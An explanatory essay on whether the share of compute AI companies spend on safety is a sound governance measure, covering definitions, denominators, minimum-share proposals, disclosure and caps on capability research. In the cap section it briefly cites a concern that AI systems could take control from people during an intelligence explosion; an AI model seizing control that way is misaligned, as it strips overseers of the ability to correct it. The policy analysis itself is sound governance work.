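# Is the share of compute spent on safety a useful measure for governing AI?

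## What a safety share measures

An AI company's safety share is the compute or money it spends on safety, divided by a stated total. Companies that build the most capable AI models face calls to promise a minimum share, publish their current share, or accept a legal minimum. Part of the measure's appeal is that chip use and spending leave records, whereas safety itself is hard to measure. However, people count different things as safety and divide by different totals, so one percentage can be many times another for the same company.

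Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Engineers count it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The research group Epoch AI uses the H100 in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip rated at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. On that scale, Amazon's Trainium2 chip equals about two thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals about two and a half.

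Language models are trained in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. Developers usually do safety training at this stage, for example by teaching the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Developers can do it, and so can outsiders, most easily with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download.

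Alongside these stages, companies run many small experiments to find out which ideas deserve a large training run. A finished model also uses compute each time it responds to a customer's request, which engineers call inference. Research compute means all the compute a company uses to develop models, including experiments and training runs but not serving customers.

### Where the compute goes

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so most available figures are estimates from press reports and stock-market filings. For OpenAI, Epoch AI drew on reporting in The Information and The New York Times, which put the cost of inference in 2024 at $1.8 billion. Research compute came to about $5 billion, so OpenAI spent roughly a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers and three quarters on developing models.

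*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that about $500 million of that $5 billion, or 9.6% of research compute, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Denain and Wu define a final run as the pretraining and post-training of one particular model. They found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had just listed in Hong Kong, where final runs took 12.3% of research compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it includes the company's Hailuo video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without those models, it falls to about 12%.

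Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided its 2025 compute spending somewhat differently, at about 60% for research and 40% for inference. Epoch AI puts the amounts at $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion. It derived the inference figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, counting the remaining 60% of revenue as inference spending, and it calls its Anthropic numbers somewhat speculative for this reason. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is a firmer source. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, of which an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

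A frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable models of its day, uses most of its compute for research, and most of that research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's compute breakdowns for OpenAI and Anthropic do not list safety separately. Safety work is included in the research and inference totals, so outsiders cannot tell from these breakdowns how much compute it uses.

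### Numerators and denominators

"Compute spent on safety" can mean compute used for safety training inside one model, or for research into how to make models in general more reliable or detect misbehaviour, which may never touch a product. Some people would also count monitoring, where automated classifiers read customers' inputs and the model's outputs and flag misuse. These activities grow for different reasons. Monitoring rises with the number of customers, so a company that counts it will report more safety compute after a good sales quarter even if its safety researchers got no extra chips. Safety training depends on how many models the company trains and how much each one needs.

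The safety share depends on the denominator, which can be one training run, research compute, all compute or the company's whole budget. As a hypothetical example, if safety training had taken 1% of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, it would have been $5 million out of $500 million. For the same training, that $5 million is 0.1% of research compute and 0.07% of the full $6.8 billion of compute spending.

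A share of the final run is also a poor basis for comparing companies. If OpenAI and MiniMax had each devoted 5% of their final runs to safety training, that work would have taken about 0.5% of research compute at OpenAI and 1.1% at MiniMax, because MiniMax appears to spend a smaller share of its research compute on exploration. Denain and Wu suggest this may be because a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. But Z.ai's figures do not fit that explanation, and three companies are too few to settle it.

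The compute totals used to calculate a safety share can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI's safety compute had stayed constant, it would have grown as a share of the final run and shrunk as a share of research compute, and OpenAI could truthfully have announced either.

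If the denominator is the whole budget, it includes salaries, offices and all other expenses. Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, against $6.8 billion for all compute and $4.1 billion for research compute. If safety compute were $200 million, an invented figure, it would be 4.9% of research compute, 2.9% of all compute and 2.1% of expenses. A share of the budget should also count safety researchers' pay in the numerator, which a share of compute leaves out. Safety work that needs many people and few chips therefore looks larger as a share of the budget than as a share of compute.

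The safety share also depends on the unit of compute, even when the numerator and denominator are agreed. If a company gave its safety teams 10% of its chip-hours, all on Trainium2 chips, while everyone else used GB200s, the safety teams would have less than 3% of the computing power measured in H100-equivalents. Counting the operations performed would give another figure. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of waiting time, failed jobs and debugging. To the extent that safety research consists of small experiments, its share will be lower in operations than in chip-hours or dollars.

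### A worked example

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes an illustrative disclosure in which a company accounts for all of its compute. The disclosure is part of a scheme for logging and auditing compute. Its numbers are invented, but they are useful for showing how much the definitions matter.

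In their example, serving customers takes 19% of compute. Another 2% serves customers and produces results that the company then uses to train its models. Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, take 4%. Capability research takes 64% and other research takes 4%. The remaining 7% is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet switched on.

If the 4% of other research is the company's safety research, the safety share depends on the reader's choices as follows.

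| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All compute except idle chips (93) | 4.3% |
| Other research (4) | Research compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | Research compute plus classifiers (72) | 11% |

All the figures are correct, though the highest is nearly three times the lowest. If a law required "5% for safety" without naming the total, this company would meet the requirement on three lines of the table and miss it on two. Comparing OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% with Anthropic's figure of 6% also requires knowing what each is a percentage of.

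The assumption about the 4% also needs care. Dean and Larsen define capability research as work with any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also makes them safer. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully would probably fall into the 64%, although its inventors might call it safety research. "Other research" means research with minimal effect on capabilities, and some of it may have nothing to do with safety. Dean and Larsen chose this line because they want to know how much compute goes toward advancing capabilities. Someone who wants to know how much effort goes into safety would draw a different line, and could get a number well above or below 4%.

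Even "all compute" can be defined in more than one way. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers, on chips that the developer may not control and could not simply reassign to its researchers. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding those chips may change an estimate of a developer's compute by around 10 to 25%. If the company in the example added 25 units of this cloud compute to its total of 100, its lowest safety share would drop from 4% to 3.2%.

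### Share and amount

When compute grows as fast as it does now, the share spent on safety can fall while the amount rises. Suppose the company in the example quadruples its compute in a year, from 100 units to 400, and lets its safety share fall from 4% to 2%. Its safety compute doubles, from 4 units to 8. A critic could cite the share to argue that the company had halved its commitment to safety, while the company could cite the amount to argue that it had doubled it.

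Fourfold growth is not an extreme assumption. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. One per cent of that is about $400 million, almost as much as its total compute spending in 2023.

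The same growth quickly weakens a promise of a fixed amount of compute. Compute equal to 20% of a company's total today will be 5% of the total after one year of fourfold growth, and 1.25% after two. A promise of a fixed share grows with the total, but it commits the company to finding useful safety work for four times as much compute each year.

Spending is only a rough guide to how much compute it buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute tends to grow faster than spending. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 4.5-fold between the ends of those two years, from some 384,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. In 2026, however, prices rose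 for a time. The cost of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% by May, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Some of the growth in Anthropic's bill therefore came from higher prices rather than more chip-hours. A safety budget fixed in dollars would have bought less compute that quarter than its managers might have expected based on the year before.

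Whether the share or the amount of safety compute matters more depends on how the need for safety work grows. If the main problems are a fairly stable list of research questions, the amount matters most, and a company that doubles its safety compute has made progress even if its total compute grows faster. If each increase in capability brings new behaviour to study and new ways to go wrong, safety work has to keep up with capability research, and a falling share is a warning even while the amount rises. Unlike the amount, the share also shows how a company chose to divide the compute it had, but that choice is hard to interpret without knowing what more safety compute would have achieved.

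### Three positions on the safety share

Supporters of a required minimum argue that companies in a race will spend too little on safety unless a binding promise or a law sets that minimum. Supporters of disclosure want companies to publish how they divide their compute, mainly as a tool for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development. Governments could slow development by moving compute out of capability research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, proposes moving it into serving customers. Critics regard the safety share as an input measure, which counts the effort or money a company puts in. They want regulators to rely on outcome measures, which track how AI systems behave and what harm occurs.

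## The case for requiring a minimum share

The best-known proposal for a minimum share concerns money rather than compute. In October 2023, a week before an international AI Safety Summit in Britain, a group of researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate.

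### One third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), as published in *Science*, addresses the call to major technology companies and public funders. It would count a wide range of work towards the third. This includes work to make AI reliably safe, such as detecting false but convincing answers, keeping behaviour predictable in new situations and understanding how models work inside. Research on bias, tests for dangerous capabilities and tools to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks also count. A company could therefore reach a third while doing less work on controlling its own models than the figure suggests.

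Bengio and colleagues argue that these problems are unlikely to disappear as AI becomes more capable, and that few people work on them. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They want the work to start early because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". Without better methods, they argue, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who accept that risk. They write that more research may reduce the risks, but that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

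They also observe that, unlike capability research, safety research cannot progress simply by using more compute to train bigger models. This is a reason to set the minimum as a share of spending, which also covers researchers, and not to read the proposal as a demand for a third of a company's chips.

Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for one third. They describe it as comparable to spending on capabilities, although it would leave up to twice as much for capabilities. The publication estimate supports their view that safety gets little attention, but it covers the whole research field rather than company budgets, and it would fit a target of 10% as well as one of 33%. A third of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have cost about $1.7 billion, more than three times what the company spent on the final training runs of its released models. A third of its full research budget would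 have been even more.

Chinese scientists backed the same fraction that month. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, contains the statement of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held near Oxford. Its signatories asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" to safety of a third of their AI R&D, and asked governments to support academic and non-profit research on at least the same scale. They included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Chinese text is slightly more precise than the English about both the numerator and the total, because it refers to safety *research* and research *funds*.

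The two appeals are not independent evidence that a third is the right amount, because Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield put their names to both. The joint statement still shows that the idea had support in the two countries where most frontier developers work. A later statement from the same series of meetings may have moved away from spending. A published summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists emergency preparedness, independent audits and research on verification, but no minimum share.

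Both 2023 appeals asked companies to commit voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues proposed other tools for legislation, including legal liability, outside audits and safety cases, which are a developer's structured arguments that its system's risks are acceptable. The argument for a compulsory minimum share has three main premises: competing developers spend too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm, a legal floor would bind them all equally, and a single number is easy to state and check.

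### Why competitors may spend too little

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the first premise into a mathematical model. Several developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. If *x* is a developer's compute for performance and *y* its compute for safety, then:

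performance: p = B × x^β

safety: s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. Safety, s, is the odds that this developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless any developer causes a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss, d.

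If one of two identical developers spends enough on safety to raise the chance of avoiding disaster by one percentage point, it gains 0.5% of the prize's value, because it has an even chance of winning, plus 1% of the losses it would suffer in a disaster. Its rival gains the same amount without paying. Each developer therefore receives half of the benefit that its safety spending brings to the pair. With four identical developers, each would receive a quarter of the benefit its spending brings to the group. The public's losses in a disaster are not part of this calculation unless liability or some other rule makes developers pay for them.

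Performance spending has the opposite problem. The chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one developer can only raise its chance by lowering the others'. If two evenly matched developers moved the same amount of compute from performance to safety, their chances of winning and their bills would not change, but a disaster would become less likely. A developer that did this alone would fall behind. A required minimum share is attractive in this setting because it could get both developers to make the change together.

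That inference goes beyond what Jensen and colleagues tested: changes in the price of compute and subsidies for particular developers. It also depends on their assumption that better performance affects who wins the prize but not how much it is worth. But customers benefit from more capable models, so moving compute away from performance causes a loss that the analysis leaves out.

Their first result is that, when developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β and raises it if θ is smaller. Cheaper compute leads developers to buy more for both safety and performance. Doubling both *x* and *y* multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves only if the direct benefit of more safety compute outweighs the extra danger from better performance.

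In one example, α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. If θ is 2 and each developer starts with safety odds of 9 to 1, doubling all compute reduces the odds to about 6.4 to 1, so the chance that a given developer avoids causing a disaster falls from 90% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises that chance to about 91%.

This result means that a fixed floor can give less protection each year. Suppose a law sets the minimum at 10%, and a developer uses 10 units of compute for safety and 90 for performance. If θ is 2, the developer can double both amounts and still comply, but it becomes less safe. To keep its odds at 9 to 1 when performance compute doubles, it has to quadruple its safety compute to 40 units, which is 18% of the new total. After another doubling, it needs 31%. The floor would therefore have to rise with capability.

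Nobody knows whether the real θ is that high. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, and their assumption that safety follows a similar curve rests on a few early experiments with language models. They also had no general solution to their equations, so they solved them by computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. The model is most useful for showing which quantities matter, and a legislator could not use it to decide whether the floor should be 5% or 33%.

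### One floor for every company

In the same model, helping a single developer can backfire. Giving cheaper compute to a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces overall safety, in part because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Voluntary promises also leave a careful company exposed to rivals that spend less on safety, and the company can abandon them. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a safety team, and it dissolved the team within a year. A legal minimum would at least remove the worry that competitors are spending less.

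The AI Futures Project has drafted one of the more detailed proposals for a minimum share. Frontier companies would have to use a minimum fraction of their compute for safety research or donate it to outside safety non-profits. The minimum would start at about 5%, which the group considers low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. If this produced useful safety research without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

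The group also argues that a government could not easily use compute rules to punish a company it disliked, because they apply to all frontier companies alike. A regulator judging each company's risk would have more discretion. However, the same percentage burdens some companies more than others. A company that already spends 6% of its compute on safety can ignore a 5% floor, while one that spends 1% must shift another 4% of its compute to safety. A US law would also bind only companies within US jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. But slower development would not by itself make Chinese companies spend more on safety.

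The premise that a single number is easy to check is the weakest of the three. A law can specify the denominator, but the numerator, compute spent on safety, is harder to determine. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate them. It therefore proposes that auditors mainly check whether companies publish the code and results of the work they count, reasoning that few companies would fund capability research and then share it with their competitors.

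### A quarter of compute at 205 points

A more recent proposal would tie the floor to capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026, asks for commitments, or government pressure for them, to devote 25% of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The share would rise further as models improve. Epoch AI produces the index by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, 31 points below the proposed trigger.

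Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, models would reach 205 in about 2.2 years, in early 2029. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment, cites a faster trend of 29 points a year in a graph of Anthropic's models by the evaluation group METR. At that rate, models would reach 205 in about 13 months, around December 2027. The graph's scale, AECI, may not match the public index point for point. The commenter also suspects that a new model family caused a one-off jump, followed by a more moderate acceleration. If so, the date would probably fall between December 2027 and early 2029.

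On either schedule, the minimum would take effect late. The proposal cites an estimate that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work would score about 210. Progress from 205 to 210 would take around four months at the slower rate and two at the faster, so safety research that began only when the rule took effect would have little time to produce results. ptd concedes that asking for 25% at that point looks like "a bad joke" compared with plans that would keep research compute below 20%, but defends it as something companies might accept.

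ptd bases its choice of 205 on a comparison of disasters. It puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the damage from the most harmful AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169 on the index. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. On those figures, AI damage would reach the scale of Chernobyl at a score between 203 and 208.

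The doubling assumption largely determines the result. It comes from a past relationship between the index and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The same calculation would put the trigger at about 240 if danger doubled every ten points, and at about 191 if it doubled every three.

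The 25% comes from nuclear power as well. ptd reports, as a lower bound, that safety often accounts for 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and uses the midpoint. But that spending resulted from the safety standards regulators set, not from a requirement to spend a quarter of the money on safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how growing safety regulation in the 1970s and 1980s increased the materials and labour that plants needed, and sometimes forced builders to redo work halfway through construction. Regulators introduced some of the rules in response to accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

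Nuclear costs are also a poor guide to how much safety the money bought. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found that the cost of US reactor containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulations explained only part of the increase. Costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site, made up more than half of the rapid rise in plant costs from 1976 to 1987. A high safety share may therefore partly reflect inefficient construction.

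Suppose a plant costs $8 billion, including $2 billion, or 25%, for safety equipment. If engineers find a way to build equally good equipment for $1 billion, the plant costs $7 billion and its safety share falls to 14%. A safety standard would let the builder keep the saving, but a rule requiring a 25% share would put the builder in breach, even though the plant would be as safe as before. An AI company that found a way to make its models behave using less compute would face the same problem, unless it had other useful safety work to use the compute for.

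The comparison suggests that an industry with catastrophic risks may need to spend a large part of its budget on safety. But it is a better guide to the cost of safeguards on a particular AI system, which resemble equipment in a particular plant, than to how much general safety research a company should do.

### Is an imperfect floor better than none?

The best reply to these objections is that a minimum share does not have to be exact to be useful. If companies would otherwise spend 1 or 2%, then requiring 5%, 25% or 33% would each be an improvement, and waiting for a perfect measure means accepting whatever share competition produces in the meantime. ptd values the minimum partly because it would set a precedent, making stronger rules easier to introduce later. The AI Futures Project calls compute allocations an imperfect proxy for lower risk, but recommends them as an earlier step because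 a good system of independent risk assessment would take longer to prepare.

A minimum share may also support work that other rules neglect. The AI Futures Project warns that risk assessments could reward companies for keeping their current systems safe while giving them too little reason to fund long-term research. A minimum share can support such research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates that committing early to a fixed share has little downside unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

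This reply is persuasive for a low minimum that a regulator can revise. It is weaker for a high one, because a wrong number does more damage the higher it is. A minimum could also do harm if companies above it treated it as permission to cut back, or if legislators who had passed it felt less need for rules about how AI systems behave.

### The legal position

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not set a minimum share of compute for safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

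Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. The publication Transformer reported their main provisions that month, and none of those provisions sets a minimum share of spending or compute for safety. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes a compulsory safety share unlikely. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

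Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and criticism of it has also focused on matters other than a minimum share. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and objects that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to regulating compute shares, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator might enforce such a limit by capping the compute that companies use for capability research. Companies could comply by using that compute to serve customers instead, without devoting any more compute to safety.

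## The case for publishing the share and using it to slow capability research

Supporters of disclosure see the safety share as one figure in a full account of a company's compute. They are mainly interested in capability research, which uses far more compute and which many of them hope to limit.

The idea gained ground in 2026, as AI systems did more of the work in AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers in an essay to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

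*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts Amodei's call for a slowdown with evidence that his own company was speeding up. METR, the evaluation group, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could make this estimate only because Anthropic had given it access to internal data for about 11 weeks.

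### Why supporters focus on compute

AI research needs skilled people, ideas and data as well as compute. An outsider can hardly count ideas, and a company can move a researcher from safety to capabilities without leaving much of a trace. Compute is easier to track because it comes from chips that a company must buy or rent and then schedule. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*) and suggests that it could be critical for controlling the pace of AI development. However, an auditor can establish how many chip-hours a company used more easily than what each job was for.

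The other half of the argument is that moving compute out of capability research slows it down. Researchers think of ideas and write code, but they need compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula:

software progress = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. L is research labour, whether by people or AI, C is research compute, and k is a constant. If labour stays the same, halving research compute slows progress by about 27%, and cutting it by 70% slows progress by about 42%.

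More labour can make up for lost compute. After a 70% cut in compute, a company would progress as fast as before if its research labour became 2.7 times as productive. AI might provide such a boost, but AIs doing research also run on chips, so a cap that counted their compute would limit that boost.

Tadepalli uses the formula to reinterpret METR's estimate that 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, and that AI's part falls to less than half once this is taken into account. If so, limits on research compute would affect more of the acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. The exponents in the formula are another researcher's modelling assumption, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this equation.

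A government could instead delay large training runs, which are easier to spot than thousands of experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, objects that researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime, creating a "software overhang" of unused methods. Capabilities could then jump when the government allowed the next run, and other countries could steal the methods before that. Such a rule might also miss most research compute, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

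Lifland also argues that nearly all pacing rules depend on knowing where compute goes, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a law made companies wait before using a new model for their own research, inspectors would have to check that no unreported chips were running the model. This is a good reason to let auditors verify the split but a weaker reason to publish it, and Lifland accepts that public disclosure is less necessary than verification.

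### What Anthropic disclosed

Five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. About 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

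That may have cost around $14 million for the week. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so if two thirds of it paid for research, research compute cost about $230 million a week.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic called the 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic also said that safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so the percentage does not directly measure the company's overall safety effort.

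The first omission could matter a great deal. If a tenth of research compute served both safety and capability, counting all of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%. But the strict definition is the useful one for pacing, because work that serves both purposes still makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen also exclude such work from safety.

Data from a single week also can't show a trend, and that week may not have been typical. If a large training run had increased research compute by half that week while safety work stayed the same, the share would have been 4%.

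IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers the measurements prototypes, and that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. It says it expects its numbers would change if companies coordinated on pacing.

### What the split can reveal

Six months before Anthropic's disclosure, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and the effects of that change. Metric 12 is the distribution of compute usage. A company would report how many computing operations it uses for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, running models internally and serving customers.

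They are mainly interested in the compute a company uses to run models internally, for example as coding or research agents. If this grows faster than the compute for serving customers, AI is probably doing more of the company's research. If both double, the company may simply have grown.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Frontier companies probably track compute closely already, because they have to control costs and because pretraining takes months of planning and reserved hardware. Sorting computing jobs into categories is the hard part. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending, but these lack that detail.

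They also list several drawbacks. Companies may classify similar work differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. A more efficient method can reduce the compute an activity uses without reducing the activity itself. How a company splits compute between internal use and customers may depend on market conditions and investor demands. The figures are also commercially sensitive, since they show rivals how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

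For that last reason, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly combining figures across the industry. Dean and Larsen want each company to publish its split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. A government could learn from an industry total that capability research was growing, but not whether a particular company was keeping to a limit. The total also could not reassure competitors that a company was slowing down as it claimed. Dean and Larsen hope such reassurance would start a "race to the top".

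Metric 12 has no category for safety research. To compare progress in safety and capabilities, Chan and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on both kinds of research task and surveying staff about how much AI speeds up their work. They therefore support tracking compute, but offer little support for using the safety share to measure safety.

### Proposals to cap capability research

Dean and Larsen illustrate a cap with the invented company whose accounts they also use to explain disclosure. The capped total includes capability research and any customer use whose results feed into training. In the example, that total falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%.

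| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points that the cap frees, 32 go to customers. Safeguard classifiers and other research get 7 each.

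Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. They think a year would most likely not be enough to stop AI systems from taking control from people, and they want governments to use the time to prepare more durable rules. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

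A percentage cap delays the growth of capability research without stopping it. If the company's total compute quadruples in a year, from 100 units to 400, a 20% cap would then allow 80 units of capability research, more than the 66 used before the cap. Capability research would return to 66 units after about ten months. Under a 15% cap, this would take about 13 months. That is close to Dean and Larsen's one-year estimate, though the agreement may be partly luck, because progress also depends on research labour. To hold capability research at a fixed level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount of compute used for it.

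Any cap also needs an agreed definition of capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel capability research as something else.

Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a constant 10% cap, from conditional pacing, which applies only when a risk assessment or capability threshold triggers it. IFP favours a conditional version, in which policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, make AI systems safer, or help society withstand the misuse of AI.

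IFP's plan is narrower than Dean and Larsen's because it targets particular automated research, and it sets no percentage. AI could still improve much faster under the plan than it does today. IFP also leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. IFP's caution reflects the mixed evidence available in August. Anthropic's own tests showed its recent models improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. METR's November estimate has since strengthened the evidence of acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

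The choice between a conditional rule and an unconditional cap depends partly on how much warning governments would get. A conditional rule avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless. But Chan and colleagues point out that many of their measures record automation that has already happened, so governments may have much less time to act once the figures look alarming. An unconditional cap doesn't rely on a timely warning, but it slows research even if the danger never appears.

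### A cap is different from a safety floor

A company can comply with a cap on capability research without giving safety the minimum a floor would guarantee, and it can meet the floor without limiting its capability research.

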